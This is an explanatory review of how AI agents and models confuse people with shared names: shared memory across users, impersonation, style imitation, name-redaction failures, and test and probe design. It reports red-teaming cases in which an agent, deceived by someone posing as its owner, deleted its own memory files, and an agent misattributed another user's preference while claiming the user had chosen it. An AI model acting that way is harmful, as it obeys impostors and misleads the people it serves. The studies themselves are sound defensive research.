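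These rates come from one older model and from instructions that the researchers designed to cause errors, so they don't show how often this happens in a real office. But they do show that the problem can occur without a malicious user. In one Slack case, a user and the agent agreed that the general channel was only for official announcements. When someone else later asked the agent to post a survey in the channel with the most members, the agent posted it in a smaller one.

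Here the agent applies one person's habit to everybody, which is almost the reverse of generic treatment. It may know who gave the instruction but not notice that it was meant only for that person's own work.

Yang, Li and colleagues tried to remove personal instructions before saving anything. This reduced the effect on Slack from 57% to 6% of runs, but only from 71% to 33% and from 60% to 41% on the hospital databases. The agent had also saved the code it wrote for the first user, so the line that counts the past 12 months remained even when the sentence about them was removed.

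Most of these failures would be hard for a user to notice. Wrong answers, rather than missing ones, made up 98% of the failures on one hospital database and 59% on the other. A user who sees a plausible patient count has no reason to suspect that it came from a colleague's definition.

### Is it worth sharing memory at all?

Nora and Emil could avoid many of these problems by using separate assistants. But then Nora's assistant would have to work out how to file a form that Emil's had already filed many times.

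*Learning from Others, Acting for You* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes ShareMem, a system designed to keep this benefit without mixing up the users. The system shares general procedures but stores each person's preferences separately. For example, the agent might follow a shared note to check which drink options a customer likes, then look up the answer in the memory stored for that customer.

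In tests with four models, sharing procedures across users raised the share of correct steps on websites by 2.35 to 4.10 percentage points, compared with memory that contained only the user's own procedures and preferences. It also raised average success in tasks such as ordering food and booking travel by 1.25 to 2.46 points, and scores on a 100-point coding test by 0.16 to 2.91 points.

These gains are modest, and they shrink as the user's own agent knows more of the websites it needs. For one of the models, Qwen 3.6-27B, sharing added 4.10 points when users had no earlier experience of the website they needed, and 1.30 points when about half of the tasks involved a website the user's agent already knew. The benefit disappeared when almost all of the tasks involved a familiar website. Two accountants who do the same work every week may therefore gain little from sharing.

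Hu, Zhao and colleagues also tried sharing preferences, labeling each one with its source and telling the agent that other people's preferences were only weak hints. Average success was lower than with ShareMem for all four models, on both the service tasks and the coding test. In one case, a user's own memory showed that she liked her milk tea with extra ice, while another user had once ordered the same drink hot. The agent ordered hers hot and said she had chosen it that way before.

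The researchers looked for such errors among the failed tasks where the agent had seen other people's preferences. They confirmed these errors in 3.45% of 6,809 failed service tasks and 3.38% of 4,904 failed coding tasks. The highest rate was 10.69%, for Gemma 4 on coding. A language model made these judgments, and its first screening could have missed cases, so the true rates may be higher.

Labels thus worked less well here than in the password experiment, possibly because an agent that doesn't know how someone likes their tea can treat another person's taste as a reasonable guess. In the password case, an agent that knows a login is Norman's can look up the right one instead. Keeping other people's preferences out of the context prevents the agent from basing guesses on them.

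Developers can keep users' information apart in several ways. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes experiments by Mudgal and colleagues, with invented users, in which a shared search returned other people's notes. Giving each user a separate store prevented this kind of leak, as did filtering notes by owner or checking ownership after the search but before the agent used the results.

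The last two methods need a reliable record of each note's owner, which is hard to reconstruct later. So and colleagues gave a language model a list of all 99 users and asked it to work out who owned login notes that didn't name their owner. It identified the owner of 69% of the notes, but failed on every note where the username was a phone number. Recording the owner is much easier when the note is saved, because it is then clear whom the agent is serving. The name should come from the login system, since someone in the chat could pose as another person.

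## Does merging make impersonation easier?

An impostor who messages the agent of Nora Halvik, the accountant, gains if the agent treats anyone who uses her name as her. An impostor can also have a language model write to other people as Nora. Merging seems to make this harder, because a model that treats Nora as a typical accountant won't write much like her.

### Posing as an agent's owner

In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty researchers spent two weeks probing AI agents for weaknesses. The agents used email and the messaging platform Discord, and each had an owner who controlled it. In one case, a researcher posed as an agent's owner. In a channel where the agent had already dealt with this researcher, it recognized the account and refused to cooperate. In a new private channel, it had no history to compare with, so it relied on the displayed name and the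 tone of the messages. It wrongly attributed the messages to its owner and followed instructions to delete its own memory files.

This case study doesn't show how often impersonation succeeds. Several researchers had tried to pose as the owner and failed before one succeeded, and the team didn't document every failed attempt.

Shapira and colleagues recommend putting the owner's permanent account identifier into the agent's instructions. The identifier stays the same when a displayed name changes, so the agent could check it in any channel. But it works only on the platform that issued it. An agent that also reads email or uses other services needs an equally stable identifier for each, and some may not offer one.

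### Why knowing someone well doesn't authenticate a message

Better internal representations can improve identification (working out whom a message appears to come from) without providing authentication (establishing that it really comes from that person).

Suppose Nora's agent had a perfect internal representation of her, distinct from those of her namesakes. If an impostor sent exactly the words Nora would have sent, in the same context, the model would receive the same tokens and compute the same numbers. No improvement to the model would let it tell the two messages apart, so evidence of who sent the message has to come from somewhere else, such as a login that only Nora can use.

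A person's writing style is still some evidence of who wrote something. In *Assessing Capabilities of Large Language Models in Social Media Analytics*, Davoudi, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) gave models 20 posts by a Twitter user and asked whether the same user had written each of 40 more, half of which were by other people. GPT-4, the best of the older models in the test, had an average F1 score of 0.845, which here is close to the share of correct answers.

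An accuracy of 85% is too low for a security check. Suppose one in every 100 messages sent in Nora's name comes from an impostor, and a check of her writing style is right 85% of the time for both real and false messages. Out of 10,000 messages, the check catches 85 of the 100 false ones and misses the other 15. It also flags 1,485 of the 9,900 real ones, so only about 5% of the flagged messages are false. A deliberate imitator would probably get past the check more often, because the other Twitter users in the test were not trying to sound like anyone else.

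People are not always sure of their own writing style either. In a survey for the same study, Davoudi and colleagues asked 19 people how likely they would be to write certain posts, most of which a model had written in their style. The researchers excluded seven participants who did not rate their own real posts as probably theirs, though some of them may have answered carelessly.

An agent can also be too suspicious. In another case from *Agents of Chaos*, a researcher posing as two agents' owner emailed them that someone had taken over the owner's accounts. Both agents rightly refused to believe it. But they checked by asking the account that had supposedly been stolen, and a thief using it would have given the same answer. Each also took the other's agreement as reassurance, although both relied on that account. If the story had been true, the real owner would have had no way to convince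 them.

Names and writing style can be even weaker evidence for organizations. Suppose Nora's agent regularly pays a supplier called Brygga Foods and receives an invoice from Brygga Food Services, which could be the same company under a fuller name or a different company. If the agent insists on an exact match, it will reject genuine invoices, since companies often use several versions of their names, but if it accepts near matches, it may pay a stranger. Writing style hardly helps, because many employees write for one company and business letters sound much alike. The payment details already in Nora's records are better evidence than the name or the style.

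### How well do models imitate ordinary people?

In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, Gupta and Ishihara (2026) tested six models on 100 people who had written Amazon reviews. For each person, every model read three reviews, about 2,100 words in all, and wrote a new one about a different kind of product. The researchers then used a separate program to measure the distance in style between the new review and the real ones. They counted an imitation as successful if this distance was below the threshold that best separated pairs of real reviews by one person from pairs by two people.

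| Model | Successful imitations | Average distance from the person's real reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 32.5% | 0.30 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.5% | 0.38 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1.5% | 0.49 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 0% | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0% | 0.45 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 0% | 0.48 |

Two real reviews by the same person were 0.20 apart on average, and reviews by different people were 0.37 apart. So every model except Gemini produced imitations that were at least as far from their targets as a stranger's reviews typically are. For the two GPT models, DeepSeek and Grok, the imitations of different people also clustered together, largely apart from the real reviews. This is a kind of generic treatment, but the typical writer each of these models fell back on sounded like the model itself.

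Gemini's lead came largely from copying. It reproduced about 700 sentences word for word under each of two prompts, one of which included an instruction not to copy. By the same count, the reviewers' own texts repeated only 58.

People who wrote consistently were easier to imitate, but an unusual style made no reliable difference. The researchers chose the 100 most consistent of 2,144 reviewers, so most people would probably be harder to imitate than these results suggest. But the models date from around the end of 2025, and newer ones may be better at imitation.

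*Catch Me If You Can?* (Wang, Tripto and colleagues, 2025) covered more kinds of writing, with 400 authors, and tested older models such as GPT-4o. The researchers gave each model a summary of a real text and five samples of its author's writing, and asked it to write the text as the author would. A trained classifier then judged whether the imitation and the original had the same author. The table shows the range of results for the four models that the researchers also tested without samples.

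| Kind of writing | Judged same author, with five samples | Judged same author, without samples |
|---|---|---|
| News articles | 95–97% | 93–94% |
| Emails | 96–97% | 85–86% |
| Forum posts | 56–66% | 49–57% |
| Blogs | 17–21% | 8–10% |

For news, a model that had never seen the journalist's writing scored almost as well as one that had, so the high scores mostly reflect the subject and the conventions of news. A second test gives better evidence of imitation in email. Another classifier, choosing among 150 people, placed the right author in its top five 56–62% of the time when the model had samples of that person's writing, compared with 27–29% when it had none. Increasing the number of samples from two to ten made little further difference.

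### Are famous writers easier to imitate?

Models have read far more by and about famous writers, which should help models imitate them. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) compared AI imitations of 50 award-winning authors with imitations by people with graduate training in creative writing. When the researchers fine-tuned a model (trained it further) on an author's books, both expert and general readers preferred its imitations to the human ones. In a related paper, *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), researchers bought the ebooks of 30 living authors and fine-tuned GPT-4o on each author separately.

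An author's fame alone was not enough for the models to imitate them convincingly. When the models worked only from a prompt, AI detectors flagged 97% of their texts as machine-written, compared with 3% after fine-tuning. The difference seems to depend on how much of an author's work is used for fine-tuning. A little-known person may also have years of messages that someone could use this way, in which case being little known would protect Nora only from people who don't have her messages.

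These results can't show how much easier famous writers are to imitate than ordinary people, because the studies measured imitation differently. Readers compared AI imitations of famous writers with human ones, but didn't judge whether the famous writer had written the text. The studies of ordinary people used automatic tests of authorship.

### Whom does a generic imitation fool?

An imitation that fails an authorship test can still fool a reader. In *IMPersona* (Shi, Jimenez and colleagues, 2025), 114 people chatted for three minutes with either someone they knew or a model imitating that person. The models imitated 12 people, all of whom had agreed to it. Participants took the best fine-tuned model for a human in 44% of its conversations and the best prompted model in 25%. They recognized the real person as human only 71% of the time.

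How often participants texted the person helped predict whether they would detect the imitation, but how close they were to the person did not. Some friends and siblings who rarely exchanged messages with the person had trouble. This may be because readers compare a message with the ones they remember. Nora's business partner has read thousands of her messages and may notice a wrong greeting. A new client has read none and can only compare the message with what an accountant would normally write, which a generic imitation would match.

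So a model that knows little about Nora will imitate her less faithfully, but the imitation can still do harm. Gupta and Ishihara warn that even the weaker models' texts could mislead ordinary readers. But the evidence for this is indirect, because every participant in the chat study knew the person being imitated to some degree. They also knew they might be talking to an AI, which a new client would have no particular reason to suspect.

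Questions about the present, such as where the person was at that moment, consistently exposed the models. The models had no access to current information, so these questions may work less well against an agent that can search the web or read a calendar.

A generic imitation can also do harm when nobody intends to deceive. Nora's assistant imitates her whenever it drafts a letter in her name. Suppose her professional association asks members about a proposed April reporting deadline. Nora wants it moved, but the assistant has no record of her view and writes that the date suits her, as it would suit most accountants. The tests of personalization showed the same pull toward the group's typical opinion, but here that opinion is sent under a real person's signature. If Nora approves the letter in a hurry, the association will count her as a supporter.

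A better imitation of her style would make this error harder to catch, since a colleague who knows how she writes would have less reason to question the letter's claims. Most tests of imitation don't check for this error. Wang and colleagues gave the models the content of each text, so their results cover how a text sounds, not whether its opinions are the author's. Shi and colleagues left the content to the models and found that the fine-tuned ones sometimes abruptly changed opinions mid-conversation.

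### When a model doesn't recognize a name as a person

Personal details make an imitation more convincing, so it matters whether software removes them, or the names attached to them, before other people see a text. Companies increasingly use language models as privacy filters, but a filter can remove a name only if it detects it.

*Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?* (Pham, Kairouz and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on more than 12,000 real but unusual names, each one letter different from the name of a place, an organization, a syndrome, a mineral or a bacterium. "Versache", for example, is a real person's name that resembles that of the fashion company Versace. The names appeared in two-sentence texts that could describe either a person or a thing. GPT-5 recognized 97% of common first names as people, but only 72% of the unusual names and 59% of those that resembled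 organizations' names.

The texts were hard for people too. In a survey of 204 volunteers that focused on names models often got wrong, respondents correctly classified about two-thirds of the unusual names. But people would rarely overlook a name entirely, as the models sometimes did.

For a privacy filter, overlooking a name is usually worse than giving it the wrong label. If the filter also removes the names of organizations, it will still remove a person's name that it mistakes for a company's. Pham and colleagues tested this with Clio, a system in which Anthropic's Claude summarizes users' conversations so that the company can study them without reading them. Claude has instructions to leave out all proper nouns. On invented conversations, the summaries included 3.9% of the unusual names on average, but none of the names that resembled organizations. They included 7.6% of common names,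 mostly because of names such as Austin and Virginia that are also places.

The average for unusual names rose to 18.2% when the conversation contained an ordinary request that Claude could mistake for an instruction to itself, while the average for common names stayed the same. People with unusual names therefore had weaker protection only when the conversation contained such a request.

Newer models recognize such names more reliably. In the researchers' later tests, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Flash found 92–93% of the unusual names, but that result is for recognizing names, not removing them from summaries.

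## How can a test tell merging from ignorance and invention?

A wrong answer about Nora Halvik, the accountant, may be a fact about the surgeon, a guess based on accountants in general or a pure invention. All three count as the same error in an accuracy score. To tell them apart, researchers need to know the facts about both women and how often a wrong answer would match the surgeon's facts by chance.

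### Choosing people, facts and context

The test uses pairs of people with the same full name, in which person A is better known than person B. Some pairs should include a celebrity and an obscure person, and others two obscure people, to show whether the difference in fame matters.

*The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (Li and Shi, 2026) measures fame by asking 36 models about 4,685 people, tools and other entities and calculating the share of models that give at least one specific, correct fact that was not in the question. Recent Nobel laureates in physics scored 0.98, working researchers 0.40 and gold medalists at the International Mathematical Olympiad 0.12 (about four of the 36 models). Invented people scored 0.02 or less. The score can't detect merging, though, because it gives zero to a namesake's biography, an invented one and a refusal alike.

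For each pair, the researchers collect facts that differ between A and B, such as birth year, university and employer. Facts with many possible values work best, because a guess about a fact with only two possible values would match A's half the time.

Each question then comes in several versions. One gives only the name, another adds B's profession, and a third also adds her town. A fourth describes B without naming her, to test whether the description alone identifies her. The context must not give away the answer, so Li and Shi included a person's role, affiliation and field but never their works or dates.

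If the question contains only the name, an answer about A isn't necessarily wrong, because the name could refer to A. Only versions of the question that rule out A should count toward the rate of merging.

Each answer goes into one of four categories: B's fact, A's fact, another error, or an abstention. Asking which person the user means counts as an abstention. Abstentions need their own category because counting them as errors can make a careful model look ignorant. When Chen and Zhang gave models only names, GPT-5.6 Terra scored far lower than Qwen3-8B because it was often unsure, but 96.5% of the answers it committed to were right.

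A person or another model has to compare each answer with the facts about both people. Measuring each answer's similarity to a reference text doesn't work well. Li and Shi found that similarity averaged 0.88 for answers that showed real knowledge and 0.80 for those that didn't. The scores overlapped a lot because an invented biography of a computer scientist reads much like a true one.

### Counting the excess

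Some of A's facts will appear in answers about B by luck. If A went to the country's largest university, a model that knows nothing about B may guess that B went there too. To measure how often this happens, the researchers ask every question again, changing only B's name to a control name that is equally obscure but has no known namesake.

Suppose the test has 200 questions about the less famous namesakes, with these invented results.

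| Answer | With B's name | With the control name |
|---|---|---|
| B's fact | 40 | 12 |
| A's fact | 60 | 10 |
| Another error | 50 | 98 |
| Abstention | 50 | 80 |

The model gives A's fact in 30% of its answers with B's name and in 5% with the control name:

excess leakage = 60/200 − 10/200 = 25 percentage points

Subtracting the control rate removes the answers that the model would have given whatever name the question used, such as a guess based on B's profession. The remaining 25 points depend on the name.

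An accuracy test would miss most of this. The model gives about as many false answers with B's name (110) as with the control name (108), but many more of those given with B's name come from A's life.

The first row shows whether the model has learned anything about B. The model gives her fact 28 more times with her own name, an excess of 14 points. If the excess were close to zero for both A's facts and B's, ignorance would be the better explanation, and the last two rows would show whether the model usually admits ignorance or makes something up.

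A control name should suggest the same sex, country and generation as B's, or the model may make different guesses about the two. But *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?* (2026) points out that a model may represent even socially comparable names, such as "Emily" and "Emilee", differently. Researchers should therefore also match names by how many tokens they contain and how common they are, and try several control names for each question.

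Changing B's name also turns her into an invented person, who is even more obscure than B. A second control group of real, little-known people with unique names would show whether this affects the results.

### How certain is the result?

Because the model answers each question under both names, the two results form a pair. Suppose it gives A's fact under both names for eight questions, only under B's name for 52 and only under the control name for two. The standard error of the difference is then

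√(52 + 2 − 50²/200) / 200 ≈ 3.2 percentage points

This gives a 95% confidence interval of about 19 to 31 points. McNemar's test uses only the 54 questions where the name made a difference, and gives the probability of a split as uneven as 52 to 2 arising by chance.

Both calculations assume the questions are independent, but they probably aren't. If the 200 questions cover 40 people, five questions each, a model that mistakes one B for A may get all five wrong. With a correlation of 0.5 between results for the same person, the variance is 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3 times as large, and the interval widens to about 14 to 36 points. Researchers can also estimate the interval directly with a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws 40 people at random from the original 40, allowing repeats, and recalculates the leakage each time.

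The choice of statistical method can change the conclusion. In Chen and Zhang's study, adding descriptions raised Qwen's accuracy by 13 points. The descriptions corrected 23 wrong answers but made nine correct ones wrong, which gave a p-value of 0.02. Correcting for the five models tested raised the p-value to about 0.10. When the researchers repeatedly sampled only one pair per person, the interval for the gain ran from −3 to 30 points.

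### Invented people with known exposure

A test of real namesakes can show that a model mixes them up, but not how often its training text mentioned each one. These mentions are hard to count even with access to the text because, as Zhang and colleagues note, the same fact can appear in many wordings. Researchers can avoid the problem by training a model on biographies of invented people.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, created 100,000 such people, and many later studies adapted their method. A sequel, *Physics of Language Models* (2024), used up to 20 million people with six attributes each. With 50 sentence templates per attribute and the sentences in any order, each person has 50⁶ × 6!, or about 11 trillion, possible biographies. Researchers can therefore show a model each fact exactly 1,000 times without repeating the same text over and over. In the version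 Zucchet and colleagues used, no fact can be worked out from another, so a correct answer reflects recall rather than reasoning.

Everyone in these datasets has a unique full name, but a test for merging needs people who share one. Suppose A and B share a name, and the training data contains A's biography 1,000 times and B's ten times. A third person, C, has a unique name and also appears ten times. If the model recalls C's facts but not B's, rarity alone can't explain the failure. If it recalls neither, ten times may be too few. If it gives A's facts for B much more often than for C, it is merging A and B.

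The researchers can then increase A's exposure while keeping B's at ten, which shows the effect of competition. Increasing both by the same factor shows whether the ratio matters or just the number of times the model sees B. Pham and colleagues put two biographies under one name, but that experiment didn't test this because both biographies were equally common.

Invented people can also have similar rather than identical names. *Predicting Training Exposure and Response Reliability in a Small Language Model* (2026) combined 40 first names with 50 surnames to make 2,000 people, so 40 people share each surname. It paired them into households with a shared address, and some questions are about two people at once. If the model gives a wrong birth year, researchers can check whether it belongs to the housemate or to someone with the same surname.

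The rate of such matches should also be compared with the rate expected by chance. Suppose the birth years are spread evenly over 60 years. A random wrong year would then match at least one of the 39 other people with that surname about 48% of the time (1 − (59/60)³⁹). A match with the one housemate would be much stronger evidence of merging.

Invented populations leave out much of what makes real people easy or hard to tell apart. Allen-Zhu and Li chose most attributes independently, so a future surgeon was as likely to study music as medicine. Real people's degrees, jobs and towns are related, which helps a model separate two namesakes but also makes its generic guesses more convincing. Real web pages also contain pronouns, partial names such as "Dr Halvik", misspellings and sometimes existing mix-ups between people. These experiments also usually use small models. They are useful for finding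 out what causes merging, but measuring how often it happens requires tests on real people.

### What can a probe detect?

Researchers can look inside a model for the cause of a confused answer. The simplest test compares the model's representations of many mentions of A and B. As the purity scores showed, mentions of different people can form separate groups, but the model may not use the difference.

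A probe is a simple program that researchers train to predict a property, such as a person's profession, from a representation. It can find information that an overall comparison misses. However, *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) shows that some impressive probe results don't require a language model.

Barenholtz used static word vectors, which give each word a single list of numbers, the same in every sentence, based on which words tend to occur together. One task was to predict when historical figures died, using a published set of 37,539 people. The score, R², is the share of the variation in death years that the predictions account for, with 1 being perfect. Averaging the vectors of the words in each name gave scores of 0.42 to 0.57, compared with 0.78 for representations from Llama 2 7B.

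Averaged word vectors can't distinguish people with the same name, so Barenholtz also tried static vectors for individual Wikipedia articles, each about one known person. For the people who had such a vector, the article vectors scored 0.80 and Llama scored 0.82, a difference that could be due to chance.

Even a high score is weak evidence that a model distinguishes individuals. Half of Llama's predictions were wrong by more than 95 years, and within a given century they were almost unrelated to the true order of deaths. The figures' deaths span nearly 2,800 years, so predictions based only on each person's century would score 1.00 after rounding. A probe can therefore score well by placing people in the right group, even if the model treats everyone in that group generically.

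A study of namesakes needs several baselines:

- **The words in the sentence.** The average vector of the name is identical for both Nora Halviks, so it is too easy to beat. The baseline should also include surrounding words such as "invoice" or "valve". If a probe identifies the right woman 95% of the time and these words alone do so 93% of the time, the model's own processing may add very little.
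- **A vector for each person.** This shows how much word associations can achieve once someone has supplied the correct identity.
- **The group average.** This baseline predicts the same thing for every accountant. A probe has to beat it to show that the representation distinguishes one accountant from another.
- **Shuffled vectors.** Assigning the vectors to the wrong people should remove any real advantage.

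The researchers should also test the probe on groups left out of its training. When Barenholtz left out whole periods of history, Llama's score fell from 0.78 to 0.19.

Barenholtz doesn't conclude that language models lack internal models of the world. The largest model in the comparison had only 7 billion parameters. The article vectors also had an unfair advantage because they came with the right identity, and working that out is most of the problem when names are shared.

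### Swapping one person's representation for another's

A comparison or a probe only reads the model's numbers. To find out whether the model uses them, researchers have to change them and see whether the answer changes. A common method is activation patching, which copies a representation from the model's run on one prompt into its run on another.

*PatchLens* (2026) explains activation patching with three runs of a model. In the first, the model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". In the second, it completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The third run repeats the Colosseum prompt but replaces the representation at one position and layer with the one from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer shifts toward "Paris", replacing that representation was enough to change the answer.

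For namesakes, the prompts could be "The surgeon Nora Halvik works at" and "The accountant Nora Halvik works at". The researchers copy the representation of the last token of "Halvik" from the surgeon's prompt into the accountant's, one layer at a time. They measure how strongly the model prefers the surgeon's workplace to the accountant's, and calculate

patch score = (patched − accountant) / (surgeon − accountant)

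If the preference is −4 in the accountant's prompt, 6 in the surgeon's and 1 after the swap, the score is (1 + 4) / (6 + 4) = 0.5, so the swap moved the answer halfway. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that the score can fall outside the range from 0 to 1, because a swap can overshoot or push the answer the other way. It also recommends testing new prompts and swapping unrelated representations as a control. Here, one control would be to swap in the representation of another surgeon with a different name. If that has the same effect, the original swap may have transferred only the profession.

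A change in the answer is evidence that the model uses whatever differs between the two representations. An unchanged answer is harder to interpret, because the model may represent both women the same way at that point, or it may still be using the word "accountant" elsewhere in the prompt.

If the model gives the surgeon's workplace for both women, the researchers have no difference to transfer. They can instead look for a longer prompt that gets the right answer about the accountant, then copy her representation from it into the prompt that failed. If this corrects the answer, the model had the fact but hadn't connected it with the name in the shorter prompt. If it doesn't, the problem may come later, when the model retrieves the fact, or the useful information may be in another part of the longer prompt.

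The number of attributes that change also matters. *RAVEL* (2024) is a benchmark for changing one attribute of an entity at a time, such as a Nobel laureate's field or birth date. *HyperDAS* (2025) gives an example that uses a prompt about Marie Curie to change the answer about Albert Einstein's field of study. One of *RAVEL*'s scores measures how often the targeted attribute changes, and another measures how often the other attributes stay the same. A test for merging can use both scores for a different purpose, to judge what a representation carries. If swapping the whole representation changes Nora's workplace, birth year and university to the surgeon's, the representation probably carries the surgeon's identity. If only the workplace changes, it may carry little more than the word "surgeon".

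Swapping can create representations unlike those the model normally produces, a problem that *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) examines. The model's answer may then reflect this unnatural state, so the results of a swap are more convincing when ordinary changes to the prompt have the same effect.

### Why a rare person may have no feature of her own

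Researchers might also look for a feature that stands for the accountant, but not finding one wouldn't show that the model confuses her with someone else. Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, could list all the London boroughs, yet a sparse autoencoder with 34 million features had features for only about 60% of them.

Whether a concept had its own feature depended closely on how often it appeared in training text. Only about 12 million of the 34 million features were ever active, and a concept had to appear roughly once in every 12 million tokens to have an even chance of getting its own feature. By the same rule, if the accountant appeared 20 times in 10 trillion tokens, or once in 500 billion, she would have an even chance only with about 500 billion active features.

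The model could still represent Nora by combining features, just as it can combine neurons. A neuron for large cities that aren't capitals and another for New York State would together identify New York City. Features for accounting, a coastal town and running might identify Nora in the same way, so researchers need to examine the whole combination.

### Tools that describe internal states in words

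Newer tools use a language model to describe a representation in ordinary sentences, rather than relying on a fixed list of features. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes models trained to answer questions about another model's representations. Researchers could ask such a tool which Nora Halvik a representation refers to. However, *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) found that these tools can miss particular concepts, so a tool's failure to answer doesn't prove that the representation lacks the information.

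In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model together. One describes a representation in words, and the other tries to rebuild the representation from that description. Descriptions that lead to better reconstructions earn a higher reward.

These descriptions were more reliable about themes than about details. For a text on Korean historical records, the tool could correctly identify the dynasty but name a king the text hadn't mentioned. This is a serious weakness for telling namesakes apart, because "a woman in medicine" may be right while the name or hospital is invented. Claims that recurred across neighboring tokens were more likely to be true.

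Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, checked four such tools that Anthropic had released for open models. The source text contradicted or did not support 76% to 93% of the tools' claims. In one example, the text gave a performer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the description gave "Kristopher Ellis" and two other invented names. The descriptions were still useful, since another model that saw only the descriptions correctly answered 79% to 86% of questions about properties of the text.

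Lek and colleagues developed a training method that limited the growth of false claims. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, reduced false claims and extended the tools to use information from several layers and positions. They also found that longer training could make the tools worse at some auditing tasks.

A description that mentions the surgeon could also be the tool's own mistake, since the tool starts as a copy of the model and may have the same associations with the name. Researchers can check this with the earlier control, counting how often surgery appears in descriptions of the accountant's name and of a matched control name. They can then test the description by changing the representation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in a description of a planned rhyme, rebuilt the representation and used the difference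 to steer the model. This worked about half the time.

### Adapting the test to a shared agent

The same approach works for attribution errors, except that the two people are users whose statements are all in the context. Suppose Nora and Emil share an agent, and one of them has agreed to let a client pay late. The researchers ask the agent who agreed.

A model could answer correctly without keeping track of which partner agreed, for example by always choosing the senior partner, the first person mentioned or the name "Nora". To rule out these shortcuts, the researchers vary which partner agreed, which one appears first, and whether the senior partner is called Nora or Emil. This gives eight versions. Each shortcut is right in four of them, so a model should pass only if it gets all eight right. Someone guessing between the two names at random would have a 1 in 256 chance of passing.

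Changing names in a long transcript takes care. *Honeyed Words, Hidden Daggers* (2026), a test of whether models notice hostility behind polite language, replaced characters' names, aliases and titles that contained names, but kept their ranks and relationships. Software checked that every replacement was reversible, and the researchers dropped 17 of the 525 questions because they couldn't resolve them or because the questions depended on the original names. Four of the five models compared lost an average of 3.5 to 9.7 points after the change, although the plot and dialogue were the same, so names can affect an answer even when they shouldn't.

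The test also needs a control for guesses. If the agent says that Nora prefers afternoons, it may have taken this from Emil's message or guessed. Researchers can delete Emil's preference and ask again. The drop in how often the agent answers "afternoons" shows what share of the errors depended on his message. Liu and colleagues similarly swapped users' histories to see how much of the benefit of personalization depended on having the right person's records.

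A test of ownership should record what the agent does as well as what it says, because an agent could name the right owner when asked and still use the wrong login. The test can give each partner a saved login, swap the owners' names and check whose account the agent opens.

### The privacy cost of testing real people

The people a model is most likely to merge with someone else are also the hardest to include in a test without intruding on their privacy. To check answers about the accountant, researchers need a file of her birth year, education and employers, details that may never have been collected in one place. Sending questions to a commercial model also gives its provider some of those details, especially when the questions include more context.

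Publishing the test makes the problem worse. Li and Shi released all their questions, reference answers and model responses, which lets others check their work. They compiled the reference answers for many of the less famous entities from the web, and much of the information concerns public achievements. But doing the same with private individuals would put their profiles online, next to false statements about them. Future models could learn from both, and the people in the test would become less obscure.

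Researchers can reduce these risks by recruiting volunteers, keeping the answers on their own computers and testing models they can run there. They can publish totals for each level of fame instead of individual responses. If A is also a private person, the researchers need consent from both A and B.

Consent also limits the sample size. Forty volunteers with five questions each would give an interval as wide as the one calculated earlier, from 14 to 36 points. A study of this size could detect leakage of 25 points but could easily miss leakage of five.

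## What should an assistant do when it is unsure who is meant?

When a message mentions Nora Halvik, the assistant has to decide from the evidence it has whether to go ahead, look something up or ask the user. How much evidence it needs depends on what it is about to do.

### What identifies a person well enough?

An assistant can usually answer a question about someone if it has the person's name and one detail that no namesake shares, and its source gives both. If the restaurant owner asks about Nora Halvik, the accountant, the assistant can rely on a staff list that gives her name and job, but not on a page that gives only the name. If two accountants share the name, the assistant also needs a town or an employer.

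Writing in someone's name involves at least two identities, the author's and the recipient's. Nora's signed-in account identifies her as the author but doesn't show what she thinks, so every position in the letter should come from something she said. An address from earlier correspondence is good evidence of who the recipient is, unlike the first match in a contact list.

Before it acts on an account, the assistant has to know who owns the account and who will receive any money. It can safely use a saved login if the system recorded the owner when it saved the login, and that owner is the person now signed in. In the password experiment, agents rarely misused notes that named the owner clearly. A working password doesn't show that the account belongs to the user, because Emil's password works for whoever types it. A payee's account number should match the one used in earlier payments.

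When several people give instructions, each message should carry an account identifier from the platform, and the agent needs a record of what each sender may decide. A displayed name, a job title or a confident tone is not enough to establish a sender's identity or authority. Even when the agent knows who sent a message, it may not know who it is about. If Emil writes "move her client to Friday", the agent may not know whether "her" means Nora or the intern.

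### When is a question worth asking?

Suppose one question would settle who is meant. Let p be the chance that the assistant has the wrong person, L the loss if it goes ahead and is wrong, and c the cost of asking, including the user's time. Going ahead costs p × L on average, so the assistant should ask when

p × L > c

If there is a 5% chance that the assistant has the wrong person and asking costs $5, it should ask before making a $2,000 payment, where the expected loss is $100. It should go ahead with a $20 purchase, where the expected loss is only $1. For a $100 payment, the expected loss equals the cost of asking.

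The loss L includes only what nobody can undo. If the bank could recover 80% of a mistaken $2,000 payment, L would be $400 and the expected loss $20, which still justifies asking a question. The assistant can often reduce L, for example by saving a letter as a draft instead of sending it. If it can confirm who is meant by comparing an account number with last month's invoice, it should do that before interrupting anyone.

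### When someone else bears the loss

Suppose the restaurant owner asks whether the accountant has ever been in trouble, and the assistant finds the surgeon's malpractice case. If it reports the case as the accountant's, the owner wastes an hour, worth perhaps $40, looking for someone else. The accountant, who isn't in the conversation and can't object, loses a client worth $3,000. With a 5% chance of error, the expected loss is $2 for the owner and $150 for the accountant. An assistant that counted both losses would ask who was meant before answering, but one that considered only its user would not.

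If the assistant decided only by adding up losses, saving enough users a few seconds each could justify repeating an unverified criminal accusation. A fixed rule works better here, as it does for confidentiality in a shared agent. The assistant should not attach a damaging claim to a private person unless the source identifies her by more than her name. Under this rule, it will sometimes withhold a true and important warning.

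### Why is the model's confidence a poor guide?

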